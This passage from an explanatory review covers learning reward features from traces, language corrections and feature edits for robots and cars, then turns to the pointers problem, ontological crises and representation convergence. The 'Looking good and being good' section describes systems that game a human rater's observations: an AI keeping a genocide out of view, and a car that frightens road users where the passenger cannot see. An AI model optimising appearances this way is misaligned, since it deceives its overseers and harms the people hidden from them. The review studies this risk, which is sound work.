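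In tests with a real robot arm, an expert taught six features. With ten traces each, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The network captured only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects. Bobu and colleagues compared the rewards built from these features with rewards that a neural network learned from full demonstrations. The rewards based on traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more recorded states. Adding demonstrations did not steadily improve the reward learned from them.

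Twelve people without experience of the method then taught three features in a simulator. Their features were somewhat less accurate than the expert's, though not significantly so, and the rewards built on them were still better than those learned from an expert's demonstrations. All twelve had a technical background, and they knew what to teach because the researchers had described each feature and shown it to them. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly.

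The researchers also made the learner's task easier by narrowing down its input for each feature. When the network received both the positions of objects and the orientation of the robot's hand, spurious correlations made training surprisingly difficult, so they gave it only one or the other. The input was a short list of coordinates, and they left camera images to future work.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to ordinary demonstrations. The person first teaches the features one at a time, then demonstrates the task so that the robot can learn how to weigh them against each other.

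A driver could hardly give a trace for "a child may be about to step out" on a real street, because the trace would have to start with a child at the edge of the road. In a simulator, she could move a child from the kerb to behind a garden wall. She would have to vary the surroundings. If every trace also led away from a parked van, distance from the van would fit all 7,500 comparisons as well as the intended concept.

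### Asking a language model for the feature

A person can distinguish the child from the van in words, without giving any traces, provided the learner can connect the words to its data. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to make this connection. Its method, ALGAE, first computes the best movement under the robot's current reward. A language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives this movement, the person's demonstration, and a description of the task and scene, then proposes the feature most likely to explain the difference between the movement and the demonstration. It also writes code that computes the feature from the raw data. The robot refits its weights using maximum-entropy IRL and repeats the process if its new best movement still differs from the demonstration.

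If the model compares a drive in which the driver brakes near a rolling ball with one in which the car keeps its speed, it might propose "distance to the nearest ball" and write a few lines of code to compute it. Many other differences between the drives might explain the braking, and the model chooses among them based on what usually matters to people.

In three simple grid worlds, the learned rewards scored between 0.99 and 1, the best possible score, when the goal moved to a new place. A simulated arm that had to keep a cup away from a laptop scored 0.90. However, the simulations used the true features to decide when the robot had learned enough. Peng and colleagues say that in practice a person would ideally make this judgement. That person would have to watch the robot in situations where the remaining error shows.

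### Marking what does not matter

Language can also help when the learner has the right feature among many irrelevant ones. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model goes through the list of numbers that describes the scene and marks each number j as relevant to the instruction (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). During training, the program adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises the reward for changing:

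total loss = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_mask = average over demonstrations of Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s)|

L_IRL measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In the experiments, the noise was a random number between 0 and 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, adding noise ε to number j changes the reward by w_j · ε, whose average size is |w_j|/2. The penalty is then proportional to the sum of |w_j| over the irrelevant numbers.

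This can show whether the driver in the earlier example slows for vans or for children, which always appear together, as long as the learner has a feature for each. If she says "I slow down for children" and the language model marks the van feature as irrelevant, a reward based on vans incurs a penalty but one based on children doesn't.

With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh the mistake if the language model wrongly marks a number as irrelevant. Setting every irrelevant number to zero would be simpler, but the same mistake would then remove that number's information completely.

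Hwang and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that hands over a mug of coffee. Nineteen numbers describe the scene: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. A simulated person could want the mug near to or far from the table, the laptop, the person or the person's face, could want it tilted or upright, or could be indifferent to any of these. This gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. A single network takes the instruction as part of its input and learns the rewards for all of them.

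Learned rewards were scored on how often they rated the better of two movements higher. A version that received the instructions but had no masking penalty needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the version with the penalty. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially with many demonstrations. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, using masks reduced the gap between the chosen movements and the best available ones by 45 percent compared with the version without masks.

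People often give vaguer instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". Hwang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5, compare the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggest what the person had meant. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4 percent of the time. The test was fairly easy because only one feature was relevant at a time and there were only six possible meanings. The next table shows how well the masks matched the true ones.

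| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that it marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear | 79% | 100% |

Clarifying the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks but made the model miss slightly more of the relevant ones. Missing a relevant number is probably worse than keeping an irrelevant one, because training then makes the reward less likely to use something the person cares about. The reward-learning test used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so its results somewhat overstate how well the method works.

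A more basic problem is that the method can treat what people leave unsaid as irrelevant. Suppose the driver on the narrow bridge says "Keep clear of the lorry". The language model might reasonably mark the cyclist's position as irrelevant to that instruction. Training would then push the reward towards ignoring the cyclist, even though the driver cares about cyclists and just wasn't thinking of this one. In the simulations, the instructions matched the person's true preferences, so anything they left out really was unimportant. A driver's remark about one manoeuvre is unlikely to be so complete.

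### Adding, widening and removing features

Successive corrections create another problem for a method that only adds features. If someone tells a robot to keep coffee away from her laptop, then her phone, then her calculator, the robot ends up with three separate features, none of which covers the next device. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* addresses this with FLEX, which lets a language model add a feature, generalise an existing one (for instance from "laptop" to "electronic devices"), or remove one by masking it. The corrections determine only which features the robot uses, and it still learns their weights from demonstrations.

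The first experiment used a simulated robot on two similar grids, one with a stove, a kettle and a fridge, and the other with dangerous terrain. In one scenario, the robot starts with features for its distance from the goal and from the fridge, and the correction is "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The robot should add a feature for the stove, generalise it to heat sources so that it includes the kettle, and remove the fridge feature. The researchers constructed seven scenarios, one for each combination of these operations. They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that only removes features from a long starting list, and with a language model that rewrites the whole list at once. The best possible score is 1.

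| Edits needed | FLEX | Add only (ALGAE) | Mask only | Rewrite in one go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

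The scenarios follow FLEX's own operations, so methods lacking an operation do badly where it is needed, as expected. The comparison with the one-go rewrite is more informative, because that model could make all the same changes but did so unreliably. Splitting the job into separate questions evidently helped. Even so, in separate tests the language model made the wrong edit in 8.6 percent of trials for adding, 5.7 percent for generalising and 3.8 percent for masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one error.

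In a longer test, a simulated robot arm carried coffee through five scenes in a row. The person first said "Go near the bowl", wrongly thinking the bowl mattered, and the robot added a feature for it. She then asked the robot to protect her laptop, and later told it to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene a phone lay in the same place as the laptop, so the robot avoided both and she was satisfied, but it had no feature for the phone. She found this out in the fifth scene, when the laptop was gone and the robot carried the coffee too close to the phone. In this sequence and two similar ones, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

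Twelve people then corrected the robot by typing. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task as intended, understanding what they wanted, and not changing things they hadn't asked it to change. The difference between FLEX and the mask-only method was significant only for understanding. The researchers assigned the preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed participants the correct movement next to the robot's. The participants did not provide the demonstrations that set the weights. The study therefore shows that FLEX can handle the way people phrase a known preference, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

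### Corrections at the wheel

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies language to driving. In its simulator, a driver steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone and may say something while doing so. The car has up to six fixed features, including its distance from cones, puddles and other cars. *QuickLAP* therefore cannot teach the car a new concept, but it can help identify which of the car's existing features a correction was about.

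Suppose the driver swerves away from a cone and passes closer to a puddle. Each feature's value rises with distance from the object, so the cone feature goes up by 0.4 and the puddle feature goes down by 0.3. A car that learns only from steering adds these changes to its weights and infers that she prefers to be farther from cones and closer to puddles.

QuickLAP uses a language model to decide which features her words refer to. For each of those features, the model also suggests a change μ in the weight and gives its confidence m, between 0 and 1. The car then updates each weight by

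(σ² · Δφ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

where Δφ is the change in the feature caused by the steering. Λ is 1 for a feature that she referred to and about a million for any other, which keeps the other weights almost fixed. σ² is roughly ((1 − m) / m)², so it is small when the model is confident. The suggested change μ then dominates the update, while at low confidence the steering does.

Suppose the model takes "Be careful" to refer to both the cone and the puddle, with a confidence of 0.2, and suggests raising only the cone weight, by 1. For "Steer clear of the cone", it suggests raising the cone weight by 2, with a confidence of 0.9.

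| What the driver says | Change in cone weight | Change in puddle weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| "Be careful" | +0.44 | −0.28 |
| "Steer clear of the cone" | +1.98 | About 0 |

The vague remark barely helps in this example, but the specific one removes the mistake about the puddle. Abi Nader and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. Averaged over all their scenes, the error in the learned weights was 0.51 with steering alone, 0.28 with "Be careful", and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone". The next table gives the error for each scene, averaged over six phrasings.

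| Scene | Steering only | QuickLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and another car | 0.45 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Several cones, puddles and cars | 0.32 | 0.21 | 35% |

Abi Nader and colleagues report a reduction of over 70 percent, but this holds only in the two scenes without other traffic.

Fifteen people then taught the car using a steering wheel and their own words, after watching the behaviour they were supposed to teach. QuickLAP learned more accurate weights than a version that learned from steering alone (p = 0.040). It also did better than a version that used the steering only to interpret the driver's words and updated the weights from the words alone (p = 0.015). In simulation, that second version had done about as well as QuickLAP, because the simulated remarks referred directly to the car's features.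 Real drivers often said things like "move to the right lane", which describes an action but gives no reason for it. One driver told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it.

QuickLAP also handles features the person doesn't mention more cautiously than *Masked IRL* does. If the driver on the bridge mentions only the lorry, the car leaves its existing weight for cyclists almost unchanged. This is the safer choice if that weight was already sensible.

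### Whether people can name what matters

In the studies by Bobu and colleagues and by Abi Nader and colleagues, and in the test of FLEX, participants knew in advance what they were supposed to teach. Hwang and colleagues generated their instructions from preferences they had defined themselves. None of these studies tested whether a driver can identify what she reacted to and put it into words.

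There are signs that this is hard, including "Move to the right lane" and the mistaken remark about the bowl, though the researchers wrote that remark themselves. Naming a concept can also be much easier than specifying it. A passenger can say that she wants a comfortable ride, but the car can't learn from that word alone how to weigh sharp braking against sharp turns. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a concept so abstract that people might not know how to demonstrate it.

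What matters to a person may be hard to describe and impossible to specify completely in words, so *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses changes in her behaviour between situations. A language model suggests hidden preferences that might explain a change, and it can ask her when it is unsure. If she drives slowly down one street and fast down the next, for example, the model might ask whether she slowed down because of the playground on the first street. She then only has to recognise the right explanation, which is usually easier than producing it. But the model will not ask about a reason it does not generate.

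### Whose common sense

A language model fills the gaps in a correction with what most people would probably mean. In the tests of FLEX, its guesses were nearly always right because the assigned preferences were conventional: keep coffee away from electronics, a candle away from things that burn, and a bowling ball away from things that break. The researchers acknowledge that the approach works less well for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

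Suppose a driver slows down beside an ice-cream van and says "Careful around that van", thinking of the children who run to it. The language model could generalise "that van" to places where children gather, or to large parked vehicles. If it chose large parked vehicles, the learner would again reward slowing near vans, which the correction was meant to prevent, and the driver would appear to have approved this.

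FLEX also has no operation for narrowing a feature. Someone who wants to protect her laptop but not her old phone would have to get the robot to drop "electronic devices" and add "laptop" again. Because FLEX uses language only to choose features, asking the robot to stay even further from the laptop does not change how much the laptop counts. She would have to demonstrate the greater distance instead.

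A wrong generalisation may go unnoticed for a long time. While the phone lay in the same place as the laptop, the robot behaved correctly despite having the wrong features. Similarly, a car that slows for all large parked vehicles would satisfy its driver on every street where the only such vehicle is an ice-cream van. Showing the driver the edited list of features would help, because she could easily see that "distance to large parked vehicles" is wrong.

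### What the words have to refer to

A language model can write code for a feature only if the data contains something the code can use. FLEX receives a description of the scene that lists every object by name, with its position and properties. The entries for the stove and the kettle, for example, both include the property "heat source", so the model can generalise from the stove to the kettle. Under its instructions, the model must base new features on visible objects and generalise only by listed properties.

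For the street with the ball, such a list might contain two parked vans and a ball with the properties "round", "moving" and "toy". The model could then add distance to the ball as a feature and generalise it to toys, so the car would also slow down for a runaway scooter. This would be useful but narrower than the driver's concept, which was about a child who is not on the list. On a real road, the car would also have to produce the list from its cameras. Code for "a pedestrian facing the road" is only as accurate as the car's estimate of which way a pedestrian is facing, and Theodoridis and colleagues found that this direction is often hard to extract from small vision-language models.

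With a sensor gap, the code has no data from which to compute the missing feature. In the earlier example, a driver brakes when another car signals, but the drone filming her does not record indicator lights. If she looks at the footage and explains, "I braked because its indicator was on," she has clearly expressed the right concept, and the language model understands it. The model adds a feature called "indicator on" and tries to write the code for it.

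Two encounters can have the same positions and speeds but differ in whether the light is on. In the notation of Bobu and colleagues' review of robot representations, the driver's observations o_H then differ, but the recorded observations o_R are the same. The new feature is a function of o_R, so it has the same value in both encounters, whatever code the model writes. Any reward built on it is also the same, so a car that relies on that reward will respond the same way both times and be wrong once.

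The model might also write code that runs but measures something else, such as how far the other car has drifted towards the lane marking. That could help predict lane changes if drivers drift before they make them. But the feature would still be called "indicator on", and anyone checking the list of features would think the car could detect the light.

The driver could help more by going through the footage and stating from memory whether the light was on in each encounter. The learner could then infer that she brakes for lit indicators, and a car whose cameras can see the lights could act on this. However, her statements would replace the missing sensor data only for the drives she remembers. A car that cannot see indicators would need her to call out every one as it came on. In QuickLAP's studies, recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds. Abi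 Nader and colleagues expect to reduce transcription and interpretation to less than a second, but with the delay they measured, a car travelling at 100 km/h would cover about 80 to 170 metres before it could respond.

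## When a human concept has no clear counterpart in the machine's model

A passenger asks her car to drive considerately. She can tell when a driver is inconsiderate, but no sensor measures this, and it isn't obvious what code a language model should write to compute it. The methods described so far need a function of the car's data that matches her concept. Such a function may not exist, or dozens may nearly match, with no clear way to tell which one she means.

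### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems pursue what people want, described the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people value things they will never observe, since most people want strangers they will never meet to be happy. More observations would not settle all of these facts, because things that look the same can differ in ways that matter. A grimace, for example, can look like a smile. Even a list of every atom's position would not be enough, because people care about other people, trees and cars, and somebody would still have to say which atoms make up a happy person.

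In a person's model of the world, trees and cars are latent variables, which she infers from what she sees and hears. Her values are therefore a function of variables in that model. Yet she wants the things themselves to go well, not just her estimate of them. If someone tricks her into believing that her daughter is safe, she has not got what she wanted.

Differences between the human's model and the machine's usually cause no trouble. An observer with a very different model could also find the pattern we call "tree", because examining one tree tells you something about the others. But some latent variables in a person's model match nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. A machine that plans with her model will make bad predictions, but a better model won't contain the ghosts' happiness, which her values need as an input. The pointers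 problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean.

Wentworth makes the person an ideal reasoner who always maximises her expected value, so the problem does not depend on human error.

### Looking good and being good

Rewarding the machine for results that the person approves of may be no safer. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so she ranks that world as highly as the others. In a few pictures she notices mass graves, mostly in news broadcasts, and ranks those worlds low, so the AI may conclude that she wants killings kept out of the news.

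The same thing could happen in a car. Suppose a passenger rates each drive by whether other road users seemed at ease, and she mostly sees people in front of the car.

| Way of driving | People frightened in 100 encounters | Frightened people she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 10 |
| Leaves more room | 8 | 4 |
| Passes close and fast, so that people react only once they are behind the car | 20 | 1 |

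If the car learns from her ratings, it will choose the last way of driving, which frightens as many people as the first. Let u be the number of people at ease. She rates the car by E_H[u | o_H], her expectation of u given her observations o_H. The car can raise this expectation by changing o_H without changing u.

She could instead judge the car's actions before it carries them out. But she can't work out all their consequences, her predictions may be wrong, and some actions may not fit into her model at all. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern person asked to judge a plan that involves genetic engineering.

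Demonstrations have a related weakness. A driver can act only on what she believes about the cyclist beside her. Her driving is therefore equally consistent with wanting cyclists to be at ease and with wanting to *believe* that they are. She can tell the learner which she wants, but it can't work this out from more recordings of ordinary driving.

### Goals written for an outdated model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies a similar mismatch between a single machine's old and new models of the world. For example, a programmer tells a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, so it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. The programmer could avoid this by defining the goal by sensor readings,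 which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects that option because readings are only a proxy for what people want, and the machine may manipulate them.

His method translates the goal from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, a table of how each action changes the state, and a table of what the machine observes in each state. A map φ gives, for each new state s, the probability that it corresponds to each old state t. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it may correspond to:

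U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

To choose φ, the method also uses a second map from the old states back to the new ones. Together, the maps should let us use either model to reproduce the other's predictions. For example, if we translate a new state into old terms, predict the effect of an action with the old model and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts. The observations should agree in the same way. The method searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total disagreement, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

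De Blanc tried this on a machine whose model of the world is a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to be at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and its sensor shows only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The model is then corrected to have five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column is for a second goal, under which the four old cells were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

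| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if only the right end counts | Value if the old cells were worth 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Both translations look sensible, but Colthurst (2013) objects that a translated goal can be well defined and still not be the right one. Suppose a robot prefers higher positions on a line numbered 0 to 9. It then discovers that the line has 100 positions, ten for each old one. Positions 90 to 99 all translate to 9, so the robot has no reason to go beyond 90. A reader replied that φ gives probabilities, so the values can rise gradually, as they do at cell 3 of the corridor. That answers the example but not Colthurst's wider point. If a robot is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another, nothing in its old goal determines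 how cautious it should be with the new one. Colthurst thinks designers have to supply preferences about how to extend a goal, for instance that the new version should be smooth and simple.

The driver and the car are a harder case than any of these. De Blanc's machine has a complete description of both models and keeps the same sensors and actions throughout. A car would have to guess the driver's model from her behaviour, and its sensors differ from her eyes and ears. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

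It also chooses φ only for prediction. Suppose the car can distinguish calm cyclists from frightened ones who hide their fear, but the driver's model has a single state for a cyclist who rides on steadily. Both kinds ride on steadily, so the map would probably send both to that state and give them the same value, even though the driver might well have wanted to know the difference.

### Concepts before values

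Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines must share concepts before anyone can align their values. One of their examples is a young child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may agree that everybody should get an equal share and still disagree about whether the shares of juice are equal. Talking about fairness won't help, because the child doesn't yet have the concept of volume.

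Their machine examples include an image classifier that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background, and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. They say the car had no concept of someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

Correct use of a word is weak evidence of a shared concept. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a speaker of an unknown language points at a rabbit and says "gavagai". A linguist may translate this as "rabbit", but it could also mean an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and whatever the speaker does will fit all three. People still understand each other because they share senses and experiences and can clear up misunderstandings in conversation. Rane and colleagues similarly recommend linking a machine's words to sight, sound and touch, then refining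 its concepts through conversation.

The argument for "concepts first" rests on examples, which support a weaker claim. The Uber crash shows that a missing concept can make a system fail even when its goal is good, but not that every concept has to match. A car that cannot identify a van's colour may still have a teaching risk of zero. Concepts don't always have to come first either, since the joint learner in the maze study inferred the person's goal and her mental model of the maze together.

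*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) makes a similar case but calls the ordering a practical matter. It accepts that ordinary training on human feedback works when the person and the machine already represent the situation alike. How much extra work concepts need therefore depends on how often their representations already match.

### Why the concept may already be there

Many researchers, including Wentworth, expect a human concept to usually have a clear counterpart in the machine's model, because a concept that helps people predict the world should help a machine too. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have the likely meanings in mind before they hear the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. The paper then proves that certain conditions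 guarantee such a counterpart.

Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may use different latent variables to explain them. The variables each of them uses must account for everything that connects the two parts. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

and

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first equation means that once you know Λ, either part gives you no further information about the other, and the second means that you can determine Λ from either part alone. Temperature nearly meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. You can find the temperature of the whole gas by measuring any small region, and once you know it, the molecules in one region give you almost no further information about those in a distant one.

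If Λ is natural, Bob's variables determine it, whichever ones he uses. His variables must capture everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λ. The converse also holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, so if Alice's concept can't be determined from X₁, he may be unable to reconstruct it.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then repeats this with the same coin. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, and on average the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first, out of a possible 1. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. Human concepts probably behave similarly, translating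 well except in borderline cases.

"The road is icy" is roughly natural, because two cars a hundred metres apart will both slide, and once you know about the ice, seeing one car slide tells you little more about the other. "A child may be about to step out" is much less natural. The ball suggests a child, but no visible part of the scene is enough to tell whether there is one.

Even for a natural concept, the theorem guarantees only that *some* function of Bob's variables gives Λ. That function could be as hard to learn as a ball detector for raw pixels. Wentworth and Lorell add that the two sides still have to work out which words refer to which latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), written by someone who is studying the theory and is sympathetic to it, criticizes the literature for having big gaps and too few precisely worked examples.

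### Whether models do converge

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different kinds of neural networks approach a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes work by Jha and colleagues, who translated between the embeddings of different models without matched examples. That would be hard if the models had little structure in common.

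Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the apparent convergence is an effect of model size. Larger models use more numbers per item and have more layers to compare, and both raise the usual similarity scores even when two representations are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling which caption belonged to which picture and recomputing the scores. They then corrected the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures.

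The correction reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure that compares only each item's ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. So better models increasingly represent the same things as alike, but there is little sign that they converge on how alike those things are.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. For each model they computed the shortest network of links that joins all the items, and more capable models had more of these links in common. When they also required the links' lengths to match, the agreement weakened and the trend with capability flattened.

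A reward computed as a weighted sum depends on how far apart a model places situations, not only on which ones it treats as most alike. Two models may agree that passing a cyclist at 1 metre is most like passing at 1.2 metres. But if one model places the two passes far apart and the other places them close together, weights fitted to the first model will give the wrong penalties in the second.

These studies compare machines with each other, but comparisons with people give similarly mixed results. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that models trained only to predict text develop a structure of concepts that predicts people's judgements well. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as fruit and furniture.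 The models' own groupings scored about 0.55 at their best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the psychologists' categories. But for most models, the correlation with people's ratings of how typical an item is of its category was below 0.2. People rate an orange as a more typical fruit than a squash, for example. The study could not include the leading closed models because it needed access to the embeddings.

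The gaps may be widest for the concepts that considerate driving needs most. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models rate 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning. Overall, the models' ratings predicted how listeners' brain activity followed that of a storyteller about as well as the human ratings did, and larger models had a more human-like structure. The models differed most from people on animacy, emotion and socialness. For emotion and animacy, the match with human ratings did not improve significantly with model size. The newest model in the study was GPT-4.1, so the gap may have narrowed since.

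Larger models didn't do much better with figurative language either. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* that models' ratings of idioms and slang resembled people's on the surface, but the patterns behind the ratings differed. They also found that three Gemma models of different sizes showed much the same patterns.

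### Picking the concept out

Even if the optimists are right that the machine has the driver's concept somewhere inside it, the learner still has to find it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure doesn't determine what a representation is about. Suppose one of a car's internal variables becomes active for children at the kerb and occasionally for large dogs. The variable could mean "child" and sometimes be wrong, or it could mean "child or large dog" and always be right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

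Convergence shortens the search. If the driver's concept is one of a thousand that any sensible learner would consider, ten well-chosen scenes, each labeled yes or no, are enough in principle to identify it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Identifying it among a million arbitrary properties would take twenty.

But the concepts that remain will include some that are very similar to the right one. Suppose "a child may step out" and "somebody may step out" call for the same driving in 99 scenes out of 100. A learner that watches ordinary drives needs about 300 scenes for a 95 percent chance of seeing one where they differ, and the driver may make a mistake in that one. Asking about such a scene is far quicker, if someone has thought of both concepts.

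Changing a concept inside a network is harder than detecting it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) located internal features that each responded mostly to one known concept, but adjusting a single feature often altered several concepts, even in idealised tests. So even if a probe can detect pedestrians in a pretrained driving model, a designer may not be able to make the car more careful around them without changing its other behaviour.

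### What "considerately" would have to mean

Considerate driving is a fair test of these ideas because it combines parts that are easy to measure with parts that are not in the scene at all.

| Part of considerate driving | What the car can measure | What depends on other people's expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving cyclists enough room | Distance and speed while passing | How much room a cyclist thinks she is owed |
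| Not making others brake | How sharply the car behind slows down | Whether its driver expected to give way |
| Taking turns where two lanes merge | The order in which cars go | Whether drivers there normally alternate |
| Flashing the headlights | When the lights flashed and for how long | Whether a flash means "after you" or "I'm coming through" |

The middle column contains ordinary features that a person can demonstrate or describe. A car that got only these right would already be more pleasant to ride with than many human drivers.

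Some of the last column can also be measured, though not from a single drive. Suppose 95 percent of drivers alternate at merges in one town and 10 percent do in another. Pushing ahead is rude in the first town and normal in the second, even though recordings of the two merges could be identical. A learner could tell them apart if it knew how often drivers alternate in each town.

But people also "expect" things in the sense of thinking they are entitled to them. Where most drivers pass cyclists too closely, cyclists anticipate the close passes and still mind them. A learner that judged by local habit would classify those passes as considerate. It would do better to ask the cyclists, although they won't all agree, and the driver whose values it is supposed to learn may not agree with any of them.

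The car could also learn from how people react, by counting how often they honk or brake hard. But it could again look good by this measure without driving well. If it tried only to avoid such reactions, it could push in ahead of timid drivers, who rarely honk.

Other parts of the concept may have no counterpart in a driverless car. A considerate driver who stops for a pedestrian often makes eye contact and nods, but a driverless car has nobody to do that. Under De Blanc's approach, the machine would look for the state of the car that best predicts the same results, perhaps stopping and lighting a lamp, if pedestrians then cross as readily as they do after a nod. That is a good translation if the driver only wanted people to cross without worrying, but it leaves something out if she also valued one person acknowledging another. Recordings of her nodding to pedestrians are consistent with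 either motive.
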